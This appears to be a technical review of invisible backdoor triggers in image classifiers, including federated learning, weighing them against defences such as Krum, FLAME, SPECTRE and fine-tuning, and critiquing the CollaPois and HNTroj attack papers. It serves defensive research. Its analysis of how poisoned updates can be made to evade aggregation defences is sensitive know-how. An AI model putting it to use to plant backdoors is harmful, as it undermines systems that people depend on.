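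Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved the first robustness guarantee for Multi-Krum. They divide a rule's squared error, the squared distance between its result and the honest average, by the variance of the honest updates. In the worst case this ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for any rule, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ the number from malicious clients. With ten updates and one malicious client that is 1/8, so the error can reach 0.35 times the honest spread (the square root of the variance). When Multi-Krum keeps nine of the ten updates, their bounds put its worst-case error between 0.71 and 1.62 times the spread. An attacker can therefore cause a larger error when the honest clients' updates differ more from one another.

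### Other ways of combining updates

The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across clients, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. For norm clipping, which shortens long updates, *FTA* sets the limit at the average length after leaving out the longest and shortest. Applied to the six updates above, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Malicious update 3.0 | Malicious update 1.05 |
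|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.333 | 1.008 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) |
| Multi-Krum, five kept | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| Median | 1.050 | 1.025 |
| Trimmed mean, one cut at each end | 1.050 | 1.013 |
| Norm clipping | 0.975 | 0.956 |

All the robust rules limit the influence of extreme updates, but none removes the influence of an update that lies among the honest ones. Dao and colleagues say this is why the median and trimmed mean fail against attackers who poison only a small part of each batch over many rounds. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, describe the common assumption behind robust aggregation that honest models stay within a limited region around the shared model and a poisoned one falls outside it.

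FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. It assumes that honest clients have different data, while compromised clients work towards a common goal. A lone attacker should therefore avoid this reduction, because no other client is teaching the same trigger. Several clients that teach the same trigger should send similar updates, whether the trigger is a yellow square or a warp. Their updates should be less similar if each client has its own trigger generator.

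Robust learning rate treats the sign of each client's update to a parameter as a vote, regardless of the update's size. If the numbers of positive and negative votes differ by less than a threshold, the server reverses the step for that parameter. With ten clients and a threshold of four, the server applies the step after an eight-to-two split but reverses it after a six-to-four split. The method assumes that a backdoor needs changes on which honest clients do not agree.

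FLAME relies mainly on the direction of updates. According to *FTA*, it groups updates by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two updates, not their length, and filters out those least similar to the rest. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to the model. In the one-parameter example, all six updates point the same way, so only clipping would limit the update of 3.0. With millions of parameters, a backdoor update that moves the model in an unusual direction should stand out even if it is short.

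### Why invisible pixels do not hide an update

A server that sees only updates has no image to inspect, so a trigger cannot deceive it by being hard to see. Pixels affect the update only through the network's response to them. For a single training image $x$ with label $y$, one step of ordinary training changes the final-layer weights for label $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[c=y] - p_c\big)\,h(x)$$

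where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_c$ is the probability the model currently gives label $c$, $h(x)$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and the bracketed condition equals 1 for the image's training label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker labels a triggered ship as a cat, and the model still gives "cat" a probability of 1%. The factor in brackets is then 0.99 for "cat", whether the trigger is a bright square or an imperceptible warp. Either way, the client has to overturn a confident, correct prediction. *FTA*, an attack paper, similarly says that when trigger generators are designed for central training, hiding the trigger in the image and keeping the model's features close to those of the original image does not make the client's update look normal.

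Other factors can affect the update more than the trigger does. The update grows with the share of poisoned images, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and it also depends on which classes the client holds. Attackers can limit or disguise the update whatever kind of trigger they use. A stealthy update from an attack with an invisible trigger is therefore not evidence that the invisibility made it stealthy.

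Certified defences are one case in which the size of the pixel change does matter, and a fainter trigger helps the defender. Fang and Chen describe CRFL, which clips and smooths the model's parameters and can then guarantee certain predictions against triggers up to a limited magnitude. A fainter trigger is more likely to fall within that limit. But the guarantees are narrow, and Fang and Chen note that certified defences tend to reduce the model's ordinary performance.

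### Smaller or larger updates?

Although visibility is irrelevant to the server, the kinds of trigger that happen to be invisible may still produce different updates. *FTA* argues that a patch requires large changes to the model because the network must learn a new feature and connect it to the target label. On this account, if triggered images already resemble the target class in the network's features, the attack can reuse existing connections and needs smaller changes. The opposing claim is that a faint trigger gives the network only a weak signal to learn from, so the client has to change the model more. *FTA* itself found that the backdoor stops working when the trigger becomes too faint, and Nguyen and Tran found the same with very weak warps.

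A simplified case shows that both can be true. Suppose only the final layer changes. Let $v$ be the weights for the target label minus those for the image's true label, with $v_0$ as their starting value, and let $\delta = h(\varphi(x)) - h(x)$ be the change in activations that the trigger causes. The true label must win by at least $a$ on the clean image, and the target label by at least $b$ on the triggered one. Subtracting one condition from the other gives $v \cdot \delta \ge a + b$, so the change in the weights must satisfy

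$$\lVert \Delta v \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{a + b - v_0\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

The claim about faint triggers concerns the denominator: a trigger that barely changes the activations needs a large change in the weights. The claim about similar features concerns the numerator, which shrinks if the trigger already pushes the image towards the target label. With $a + b = 4$ and invented values for the rest, the minimum change could look like this:

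| Trigger | Length of δ | Existing push towards target, $v_0\cdot\delta$ | Minimum change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Faint trigger, not fitted to the model | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Learned perturbation | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

A learned perturbation can be faint in pixels and still cause a large change in activations, because the generator searches for pixel changes to which the network is sensitive. In an extreme case on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that an optimised trigger reached an attack success rate of up to 60% before any client had poisoned the model. Warps and hidden messages are not fitted to the current model, so their design does not reduce how much the client must teach it. Nguyen and Tran's noise mode makes the task harder, because the client must also teach the model to ignore similar warps.

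The inequality does not determine how large real updates are, because in practice all layers change, and earlier ones can learn to amplify a faint signal. The inequality also covers only one image, while a backdoor has to work on many. Some invisible triggers, such as the steganographic residual, are also not very faint.

Similar features affect the direction of an update as well as its size. If triggered ships produce nearly the same activations as real cats, the formula for $\Delta w_c$ changes the "cat" weights in nearly the same direction as real cats would. The malicious update may then resemble one from an honest client with many pictures of cats, and such clients are common when data is non-IID. This would help the attack evade Krum, FLAME and robust learning rate. The advantage lasts only as long as the generator keeps up with changes in the shared model.

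### Predictions

These predictions are for an attacker who controls the same number of clients and poisons the same share of images whichever trigger is used, and who takes no extra steps to disguise the updates. For defences that work on updates, the distortion trigger is compared with a patch trigger.

| Defence | Assumption | Warping or steganographic trigger | Learned perturbation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
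| Activation clustering | Poisoned samples form their own group of activations | Works, but only for someone who holds the samples | Fails if activations overlap with the target class |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images leave idle | Pruning partly works, perhaps better on steganographic triggers | Pruning mostly fails; fine-tuning may help |
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern works on every image | Fails unless the model has learned a simpler shortcut | Fails unless the model has learned a simpler shortcut |
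| STRIP | The trigger works on any image and survives blending | Fails | Fails |
| Grad-CAM | The trigger occupies a small area | Shows no suspicious spot | Shows no suspicious spot |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Malicious updates lie far from honest ones | No worse than against a patch | Worse |
| Median and trimmed mean | Malicious values are extreme | No worse | Worse, though already weak against small updates |
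| Norm clipping | Malicious updates are long | No worse, perhaps better if the trigger is hard to learn | Worse |
| FoolsGold | Compromised clients resemble one another | No difference | Worse if each client has its own generator |
| Robust learning rate | Honest clients do not support the backdoor's changes | No difference | Worse if the changes match those for the target class |
| FLAME | Malicious updates point in an unusual direction | No worse | Worse, especially with non-IID data |

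## Experiments on centrally trained models

In central training, a defender can run every defence described so far except those that need client updates. The papers that introduced the warping and steganographic triggers reported that both evaded almost every defence tested. Later tests, mostly from 2022 to 2024, confirmed only part of this. Pruning idle neurons still failed against the warping trigger, but fine-tuning and a newer pruning method largely removed it. On CIFAR-10, newer filters also found nearly all the steganographic images in the training data.

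### What the attack papers reported

Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker who trains the whole model and then delivers it to a customer. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth). The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on all four datasets. Eight random warps gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, so the attack did not depend on the particular warp chosen.

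Li, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only poison training data. They used photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and pictures of 100 celebrities. The attack success rate was above 95% even when they poisoned 2% of the images instead of their standard 10%.

Models with a warping backdoor scored below Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 on all four datasets once their training included the noise mode. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they scored lower than models without a backdoor. When Li, Li and colleagues used a white square as a visible trigger, Neural Cleanse reconstructed something like it, but for the steganographic trigger it produced a meaningless pattern.

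The results for STRIP and Grad-CAM were also as expected from how these defences work. Under STRIP, warped images had about the same entropy as clean ones, and steganographic images had higher entropy than patched ones. The Grad-CAM heat maps showed no suspicious spot for either trigger. However, the evidence is limited to entropy plots and example pictures, with no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

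The pruning tests were less thorough. As Nguyen and Tran removed neurons from the warped models, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, so pruning could not disable the backdoor without ruining the model. When Li, Li and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the attack success rate for their trigger stayed above 95%, while the rate for a blended patch fell below 10%. But 20% is a mild test, since Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% before the backdoors in their models stopped working. Both attack papers also describe only the pruning half of fine-pruning, not the fine-tuning.

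Neither team tested activation clustering, but both tested a related filter called spectral signatures, which scores each training image by how far its activations lie along the direction in which the activations for its label vary most. Nguyen and Tran compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 1,172 warped ones and found that the scores overlapped completely. Li, Li and colleagues ran a test with 100 images and found that many clean images scored unexpectedly high.

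Nguyen and Tran tested only a handful of defences but concluded that "none of existing algorithms can recognize or mitigate our backdoor".

### Whether poisoned images stand apart inside the model

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether poisoned CIFAR-10 images form their own group of activations. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. The silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.47 for a patch, 0.39 for the steganographic trigger of Li, Li and colleagues, and 0.26 for a cartoon blended into the whole image. The steganographic images were therefore more clearly separated than the blended ones.

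Qi and colleagues then applied four filters to the training data (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE) and retrained the model on what was left. Of the two newer filters, SCAn tests whether a label's activations fit two groups better than one, and SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how clean activations normally vary. Without a defence, the steganographic attack had a success rate of 95.3%.

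| Filter | Patch images removed | Steganographic images removed | Clean images lost in the steganographic test | Steganographic attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 91.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Activation clustering missed every steganographic image, although SPECTRE found all of them in the same kind of data. The poisoned images formed a separate group, but k-means did not find it.

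A rough calculation shows how this can happen. K-means chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Suppose a label has $n$ clean images, whose activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along their widest direction, and $m$ poisoned images at a distance $d$ from the clean centre. Separating the poisoned images reduces the total by $\frac{nm}{n+m}d^2$, while cutting the clean images in half reduces it by about $\frac{2}{\pi}n\sigma^2$. K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poisoned images only if

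$$\frac{d}{\sigma} > \sqrt{\frac{2(n+m)}{\pi m}}$$

With 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned images, the distance has to exceed 4.7 standard deviations, but this threshold falls to 3.4 with 300 poisoned images. Even when a small group is clearly separate, the method can therefore split the clean images in a meaningless way instead of isolating that group.

Detection also depends on the type of trigger. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, activation clustering removed 85% of the blended images but still none of the steganographic ones, even though the blended images had been less separate by silhouette score. In the same test, SPECTRE removed 99.7% of the steganographic images and SCAn 97.0%, but spectral signatures removed only 19.3%. These results partly support the steganographic trigger's reported resistance to spectral signatures. Its resistance to activation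 clustering was stronger than the design of that defence suggests.

Activation clustering, by contrast, is less effective when an attacker poisons many images. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that includes both triggers, the attack success rate after activation clustering mostly rose with the share of poisoned images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in a larger version of *BackdoorBench*, suggest that the filter misses more poisoned images when there are more of them. Cluster size may also no longer indicate which images are poisoned. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, the target label has about as many poisoned images as genuine ones, so neither cluster is clearly smaller.

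Qi and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training images with the warp and plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar samples close together. The warped images formed a visibly separate group, but no removal rate is available. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nguyen and Tran's result for spectral signatures. Nguyen and Tran's attacker also controlled the training, and two groups can overlap in the one direction that the spectral signatures filter examines while being far apart in others.

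Results for these filters also vary widely between datasets. SPECTRE removed 99.8% of images with Nguyen and Tran's earlier input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10, but none on traffic signs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, activation clustering removed none of the images with a visible patch. A paper that shows an invisible trigger passing a filter therefore also has to show that the filter removes images with a visible patch on the same data.

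A visible trigger can evade all of these filters if the attacker prepares the training data for that purpose. Qi and colleagues did this with patches, partly by including some triggered images with correct labels, as in Nguyen and Tran's noise mode. SPECTRE removed none of these patched images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 94.8%. In these tests, the way the attacker taught the model the trigger mattered more than the trigger's visibility. Filters are vulnerable because, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains, the task of detecting poisoned samples cannot be defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

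### Pruning and fine-tuning

The 2022 version of *BackdoorBench* ran eight attacks against nine defences on four datasets and five types of network. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, most defences failed to remove backdoors from the PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19 networks. The exception was adversarial neuron pruning (ANP).

ANP makes small, deliberately harmful changes to neurons' weights and removes the neurons for which such changes most easily cause errors. According to Wu and colleagues, neurons that serve a backdoor are more sensitive to these changes than others. ANP can therefore remove a neuron that clean images also activate, whereas pruning by average activation would keep it. The defender needs some clean images. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* sets this at 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and reports that ANP did comparatively well there against all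 eight attacks.

Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, has two tables with figures for the warp on CIFAR-10. *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 all-to-all setting, WaNet attack (test)* has results from February 2022 for a backdoor that shifts every class to the next one instead of sending all images to one target label. *Backdoor Defense on CIFAR-10 WaNet attack* has results from May 2024.

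| Defence | Attack success, 2022 table | Attack success, 2024 table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.5% | not listed |
| Fine-pruning | 92.5% | not listed |
| Fine-tuning | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 3.1% | not listed |
| ANP | 1.0% | 13.8% |
| FeatureRE | not listed | 0.03% |

Fine-tuning, the simplest defence in the table, almost eliminates the backdoor. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide another, does slightly better. These figures are second-hand, but Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning effectively removes the warping backdoor. These results contradict the claim that no existing defence could mitigate it.

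Fine-pruning's poor result seems surprising because the method includes fine-tuning. In the 2022 Wizwand table, clean accuracy was 89.0% after fine-pruning and 93.4% after fine-tuning alone. Such a loss would be typical of a test that removed neurons and did little or no training afterwards. If so, the table supports Nguyen and Tran's finding about pruning and fits the prediction that a warp uses neurons that are needed to classify clean images and that fine-tuning can change.

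Fine-tuning works more reliably against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning often rose and then dropped sharply as the share of poisoned images increased. They investigated this using an attack that leaves all labels correct. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so further training changed it little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and disrupted the backdoor. Poisoning fewer images may therefore leave a backdoor that is harder to remove by fine-tuning.

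The results also depend on the type of network. Wu and colleagues could not implant either the warping or the steganographic backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 using the same training method as for the other four networks, so a low attack success rate on that network is not evidence that the defences work. They found that fine-tuning a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, greatly reduced attack success but also lowered clean accuracy.

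Wu and colleagues tested two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, which identify backdoor neurons by the distribution of their activations, and found that performance varied widely between attacks. They also found that ANP's results depend strongly on its settings, which may explain why it left an attack success rate of 1.0% in one Wizwand table and 13.8% in the other.

### Reconstructing the trigger and checking single images

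In the Wizwand table, Neural Cleanse changed neither the attack success rate nor the clean accuracy, which suggests that it did not flag the model. This is little evidence about warps, because a backdoor that shifts each class to the next one has no single target label. The small universal pattern that Neural Cleanse looks for may therefore not exist, even if the trigger is a patch.

Neural Cleanse also gave inconsistent results when Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with five random seeds, detecting a backdoored model in some runs but not in others. The attack success rate fell sharply when it detected the backdoor and otherwise stayed high. A single test in which Neural Cleanse misses a backdoor is therefore weaker evidence of evasion than it seems.

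Wang, Mei and colleagues criticised searches for fixed pixel patterns and then proposed FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger's effect on the model's internal features instead. Its result of 0.03% in the 2024 table shows that a defender can reconstruct enough of a warp to remove the backdoor. The claim that warps evade Neural Cleanse remains credible for models trained with the noise mode, but warps do not evade every defence that reconstructs triggers.

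Qi and colleagues later tested STRIP on other triggers, setting it to reject 10% of clean images. It stopped every patched image but only 14.3% of those with the blended cartoon, which is barely better than rejecting images at random. The cartoon is the same in every image, so a trigger can evade STRIP without varying between images, as long as it does not survive STRIP's blending. The original claims about STRIP are therefore plausible, but these tests did not check them for warps or steganographic triggers.

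### Gram matrices and image frequencies

Some newer defences, such as Beatrix, do not assume that a trigger is a fixed patch. Beatrix uses a Gram matrix to examine which features in a network are active together. Each entry in the matrix is calculated by multiplying two features' activations at each position in an image and adding up the results. If feature A has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, and feature B has 0 and 2, their entry is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. If B's activations were 2 and 0 instead, its average would still be 1, but the entry would be 4. A Gram matrix can therefore reveal an unusual combination of features even when each feature's average activation is normal.

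Beatrix could help against a warp, which changes different pixels in different images but may still produce similar combinations of features. Wu and colleagues include Beatrix in their software and note that it requires a set of clean images and the suspect training data. They do not cover it in their analysis of attack success at different poisoning rates, so the benchmark does not show whether Beatrix does better than SPECTRE on warping or steganographic triggers.

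Frequency-based detectors measure how quickly brightness varies across an image. Smooth areas consist mainly of low frequencies, and fine detail consists mainly of high ones. Many triggers add high-frequency traces that people overlook but a detector can measure. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues mapped which frequencies influence backdoored models and found that most of them relied on high frequencies. The maps for the warp and the steganographic trigger differed clearly, although the images looked alike.

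This may be because resampling weakens an image's finest detail, whereas an encoder's residual can add some. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between brightness values of 100 and 140 has the finest pattern an image can contain. A warp that samples a quarter of the way between neighbouring pixels changes these values to 110 and 130, and one that samples halfway changes them all to 120. A detector that checks only for extra high-frequency content might therefore catch the residual and miss the warp.

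The maps come from one randomly chosen image per attack, so they do not show how often a detector would succeed. Wu and colleagues present them only as a possible basis for detection. Attackers have also responded to this type of defence with the low-frequency attack in *BackdoorBench*, which uses a smooth trigger designed to avoid high-frequency traces. The model with that backdoor relied more on low frequencies.

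### What a server without the data can use

Most of the successful defences above need data that a federated server does not have. Wu and colleagues list the inputs for all 32 defences in their software, and only three need neither clean images nor the poisoned training set. SCALE-UP and NAB work on images submitted to the finished model, so they could protect it once deployed but would not stop the server from accepting a malicious update.

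The remaining defence, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), needs only the model. It estimates from the weights how strongly each channel, a group of neurons that detects the same feature across the image, can amplify a small change in its input, and removes the channels that amplify most. This could make a faint trigger easier to remove, because a small change in the image has to produce a large change in the output. A white 3 × 3 patch on a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 2.6 (with colour values from 0 to 1), while a learned perturbation that changes every value by 0.005 has a norm of 0.28. The model must therefore be about nine times as sensitive to the perturbation to change its output by the same amount. However, the backdoor's channels may not stand out, because ordinary models are already very sensitive to some faint perturbations.

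CLP's threshold would also be hard to set on a server without clean images. Wu and colleagues found that the threshold strongly affects both attack success and clean accuracy. Such a server cannot measure clean accuracy itself, so it would have to guess the threshold or rely on reports from clients.

A server with a few thousand clean images could run fine-tuning or ANP on the shared model. The results on centrally trained models make this worth trying against a warping trigger, but they may not carry over, because a federated backdoor develops under different conditions. Nguyen and Tran warped 30% of all training images, including those used for the noise mode. If 10 of 100 clients are compromised and all clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker controls only 10% of the images. Honest clients also keep training the shared model on clean data, much as fine-tuning does, while compromised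 clients can reintroduce the backdoor whenever the server selects them.

The results for SPECTRE and SCAn transfer even less well, because both filters need the training images. None of these experiments involved client updates, so they cannot show whether an update that trains a model to respond to a warp looks different from one that trains it to respond to a patch. They also provide no evidence about Krum, norm clipping or any other defence that works on updates.

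## Federated tests by attack designers: warping

Very few researchers have tested a warping trigger in federated learning. The main results come from two related attacks, HNTroj (2022) and CollaPois (2025), whose papers share five authors. Both attacks use Nguyen and Tran's WaNet warp and often succeed, but the evidence suggests this is due more to the coordination between compromised clients than to the trigger.

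Other papers discuss or use related triggers but do not test warping in federated learning. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) tried patches, blended pictures and a faint wave pattern, but no warp. *Dual Model Replacement* (2024) compared WaNet with other triggers on pre-trained models, then used its own triggers in the federated runs. *Color Matters* (2026) lists warping among work done outside federated learning, and notes that most federated defences have been tested against only a narrow range of fixed triggers.

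### How CollaPois works

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that honest clients with very different data send updates in many directions, which partly cancel out. The updates from compromised clients also partly cancel out if each client simply trains on its own poisoned data, because those data differ too.

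In CollaPois, the attacker pools data from the compromised clients and uses it to train a single backdoored model centrally. During federated training, every compromised client then steers the shared model towards the backdoored one. The attack also includes measures to make the malicious updates resemble honest ones. The method does not depend on the kind of trigger.

The image experiments used FEMNIST, a collection of 805,263 images of handwritten characters, spread over 3,400 simulated clients. The model was a small network with two convolutional layers. Lai, Liu and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter α from 0.01 (very uneven data) to 100 (nearly even) and compromised 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the clients.

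The server selected each client with a probability of 1% per round, so about 34 clients took part. Compromised clients were therefore absent from most rounds:

| Share compromised | Number of clients | Rounds with at least one compromised client |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 16% |
| 1% | 34 | 29% |

This attacker is much weaker than one who takes part in every round. Even with 1% of clients compromised, only about 5% of rounds include two or more malicious clients, so a defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates within a round would rarely have two malicious updates to compare.

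The paper's other dataset, Sentiment, consists of short text messages from 5,600 clients. Text cannot be warped, so the trigger was a fixed term. The Sentiment results are therefore not evidence about warping, but they show that the same attack works with a trigger that anyone could read.

### How many clients the attack needs

Lai, Liu and colleagues also derived what they call the minimum number of compromised clients needed for the attack to succeed in a round. They define success as the shared model moving closer to the attacker's model.

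Let $N$ be the number of clients and $C$ the number compromised. The malicious updates all point in one direction, and each honest update forms an angle $\beta$ with it. These angles follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians. All updates have the same maximum length, and malicious ones have a relative strength between $a$ and $b$. The proof assumes a worst case in which every honest update pulls against the attack with strength $\cos\beta$. On average, the attack then wins if

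$$C\,\frac{a+b}{2} \;\ge\; (N-C)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos\beta]$$

The proof replaces $\cos\beta$ with the approximation $1-\beta^2/2$, which leads to

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\ge\; \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}$$

For example, suppose the mean angle is 1.3 radians (about 74 degrees), the standard deviation is 0.2, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$. The numerator is 2 − 0.04 − 1.69 = 0.27 and the denominator is 2.17, so the attacker needs about 12% of the clients.

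The approximation is good for small angles but poor for angles this large. For a normal distribution, the expected cosine has an exact value, $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos\mu$, which is 0.262 here instead of the approximate 0.135. Using it in the first inequality gives 0.262 / (0.95 + 0.262), or about 22%. The error grows as the angles approach 90 degrees:

| Mean angle (radians) | Share needed, published formula | Share needed, exact cosine |
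|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 34% | 36% |
| 1.3 | 12% | 22% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 15% |

The paper's main theoretical claim is that an attacker needs fewer clients when honest clients' data are more diverse. The exact calculation supports the direction of that claim but gives a much smaller effect than the published formula.

Neither version is a true minimum. Lai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the shares they tested, at most 1%, lie below their bound, yet the attack worked. This is because the proof makes the worst-case assumption that honest updates pull away from the attacker's model, whereas an angle below 90 degrees means that they lean slightly towards it. Real honest updates therefore oppose the attack less than the proof assumes, so a defender cannot treat 12% or 22% as a safe limit.

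### What coordination adds

With 1% of clients compromised and no defence, CollaPois reached an average attack success rate of 91.25% on FEMNIST. Lai, Liu and colleagues compared it with plain data poisoning, in which each compromised client trains on its own poisoned data, and with two other attacks. All three did worse, especially under FedDC, a method that adapts the shared model to each client. On the text data, CollaPois beat the best of the three, plain data poisoning, by 25.56 percentage points.

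The FEMNIST gap would measure the value of coordination only if all the attacks used the same warp. The paper probably means that they did, since it says the study uses warping and its formula for attack success has a single trigger. But it names WaNet only when describing how the attacker trains the CollaPois model. The distributed backdoor attack, one of the others, normally splits a patch into pieces and gives one to each compromised client, and it is unclear how that would work with a warp.

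The earlier paper gives a cleaner comparison. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, tested nearly the same strategy, HNTroj, in a system without a single shared model. The server instead trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network, and uses it to generate a personal model for each client. There were 100 clients, each with images from two classes. The definition of plain poisoning explicitly uses the WaNet trigger, so both attacks teach the same kind of warp. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 without a defence:

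| Compromised clients (of 100) | Plain poisoning | HNTroj | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.58% | 43.92% | 33.34 points |
| 5 | 17.87% | 64.00% | 46.13 points |
| 10 | 29.90% | 70.38% | 40.48 points |
| 15 | 41.53% | 73.45% | 31.92 points |
| 20 | 50.57% | 75.70% | 25.13 points |

Plain poisoning with one compromised client probably had no effect. It scored about 10%, but so would an accurate model without a backdoor, because the paper's formula counts images that already belong to the target class. Plain poisoning also failed to implant the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Lai, Phan and colleagues attribute this to faster training, which gave the few compromised clients fewer chances to take part.

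A warp is also hard to teach by data poisoning alone in central training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) added warped images to the data used to adapt pre-trained models, without controlling the training. The attack success rate was at most 12% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and 59% at the highest share tested. The steganographic trigger of Li, Li and colleagues reached 50% and 90% at the same shares. Nguyen and Tran reported success rates of around 99%, but their attacker controlled the entire training process. CollaPois and HNTroj recreate that control by training the backdoored model centrally first.

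Coordination does not explain all of the difference in the table. Lai, Phan and colleagues set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the attacker's model and divided 40,000 among the clients, so the attacker had as much extra data as 25 average clients hold. Plain poisoning used only the compromised clients' own images.

CollaPois avoids this advantage, but its attacker may have too little data. The attacker trains on the compromised clients' validation images, which are 15% of their data. That is about 1,200 images with 34 compromised clients and just over 100 with three. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so three clients would provide fewer than two images per class on average. It is hard to see how an attacker could train an accurate model with a reliable warping backdoor on so few images. Even all the data from three average clients would be only about 700 images.

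### Results under defences

Lai, Liu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy and norm bounding give too little protection, while Krum and robust learning rate reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Their differential privacy defence caps the length of each client's update and adds random noise to the combined result, to limit any one client's influence. Their version of norm bounding also caps updates and adds noise, so the two defences are very similar.

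The FEMNIST results are more favourable to these defences than that conclusion suggests. With 0.1% of clients compromised, federated averaging with differential privacy or norm bounding cut the attack success rate to 4.55%, even among the quarter of clients most affected. The defences may have removed the backdoor completely. Digits make up about half of FEMNIST, so if the target class is the digit zero, about 5% of test images already belong to it, and a clean model would have about the same attack success rate.

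The defence stopped the warp, but clean accuracy fell by 23.83 points. That makes the defence impractical, because few organisations would accept such a loss to prevent an attack they might never face.

Several of the paper's more alarming figures do not separate images from text, so they do not isolate the effect of the warp. Lai, Liu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 74.65% with 0.1% of clients compromised, and say that 0.5% of clients can open a backdoor in 15% of honest clients with a success rate above 70%. The figures for uneven data, where attack success fell from 83.33% at α = 0.01 to 79.89% at α = 100, do not separate the two either. All the α figures are below the FEMNIST average of 91.25%, so they probably come at least partly from the text data.

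Mixing the datasets is a problem because the text task has only two labels, positive and negative. If half of the messages already have the target label, an accurate model without a backdoor would score about 50% under the paper's formula. A score of 74.65% would then mean the trigger changed the model's prediction for only about half of the remaining messages.

Krum and robust learning rate probably reduce accuracy because of the honest clients' data, not because of the attack. On a very uneven split, the single update Krum keeps comes from a client whose data contains only a few kinds of character. Updates from clients with different characters also often point in different directions, which leads robust learning rate to reverse the step. Lai, Phan and colleagues had already found that robust learning rate, applied directly to client updates in their system, could reduce clean accuracy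 to the level of random guessing. A defence that ruins the model is useless in practice, but this failure is not evidence that a warping trigger can evade it.

Whether defences worked against HNTroj depended largely on the number of compromised clients. One defence discarded the longest and shortest updates before averaging the rest. On CIFAR-10, it lowered attack success by an average of 39.72 points when one to ten clients were compromised, but with 15 to 20, attack success was still between 51.70% and 70.55%. Discarding more updates protected the model better but reduced clean accuracy from 79.75% to as little as 62.29%.

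Differential privacy showed the same trade-off. With ten compromised clients, the best setting cut attack success to 12.88%, close to the 10% expected without a backdoor, but clean accuracy dropped by 13.45 points. A weak setting left attack success at 71.74%. Lai, Phan and colleagues estimate that an attacker must compromise at least 15 of the 100 clients to succeed regardless of the defence. That is more than the 1% to 10% of clients that Chen and colleagues consider realistic.

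### Which clients the backdoor reaches

A major aim of the CollaPois paper is to measure the large differences between clients that an average can hide. Lai, Liu and colleagues ranked the honest FEMNIST clients by the sum of clean accuracy and attack success rate, grouped them by rank, and compared each group's data with the data used to train the attacker's model. Their plot of these groups is for federated averaging with differential privacy, so the results appear to describe a defended system.

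| Honest clients, by rank | Similarity to the attacker's data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.21% |
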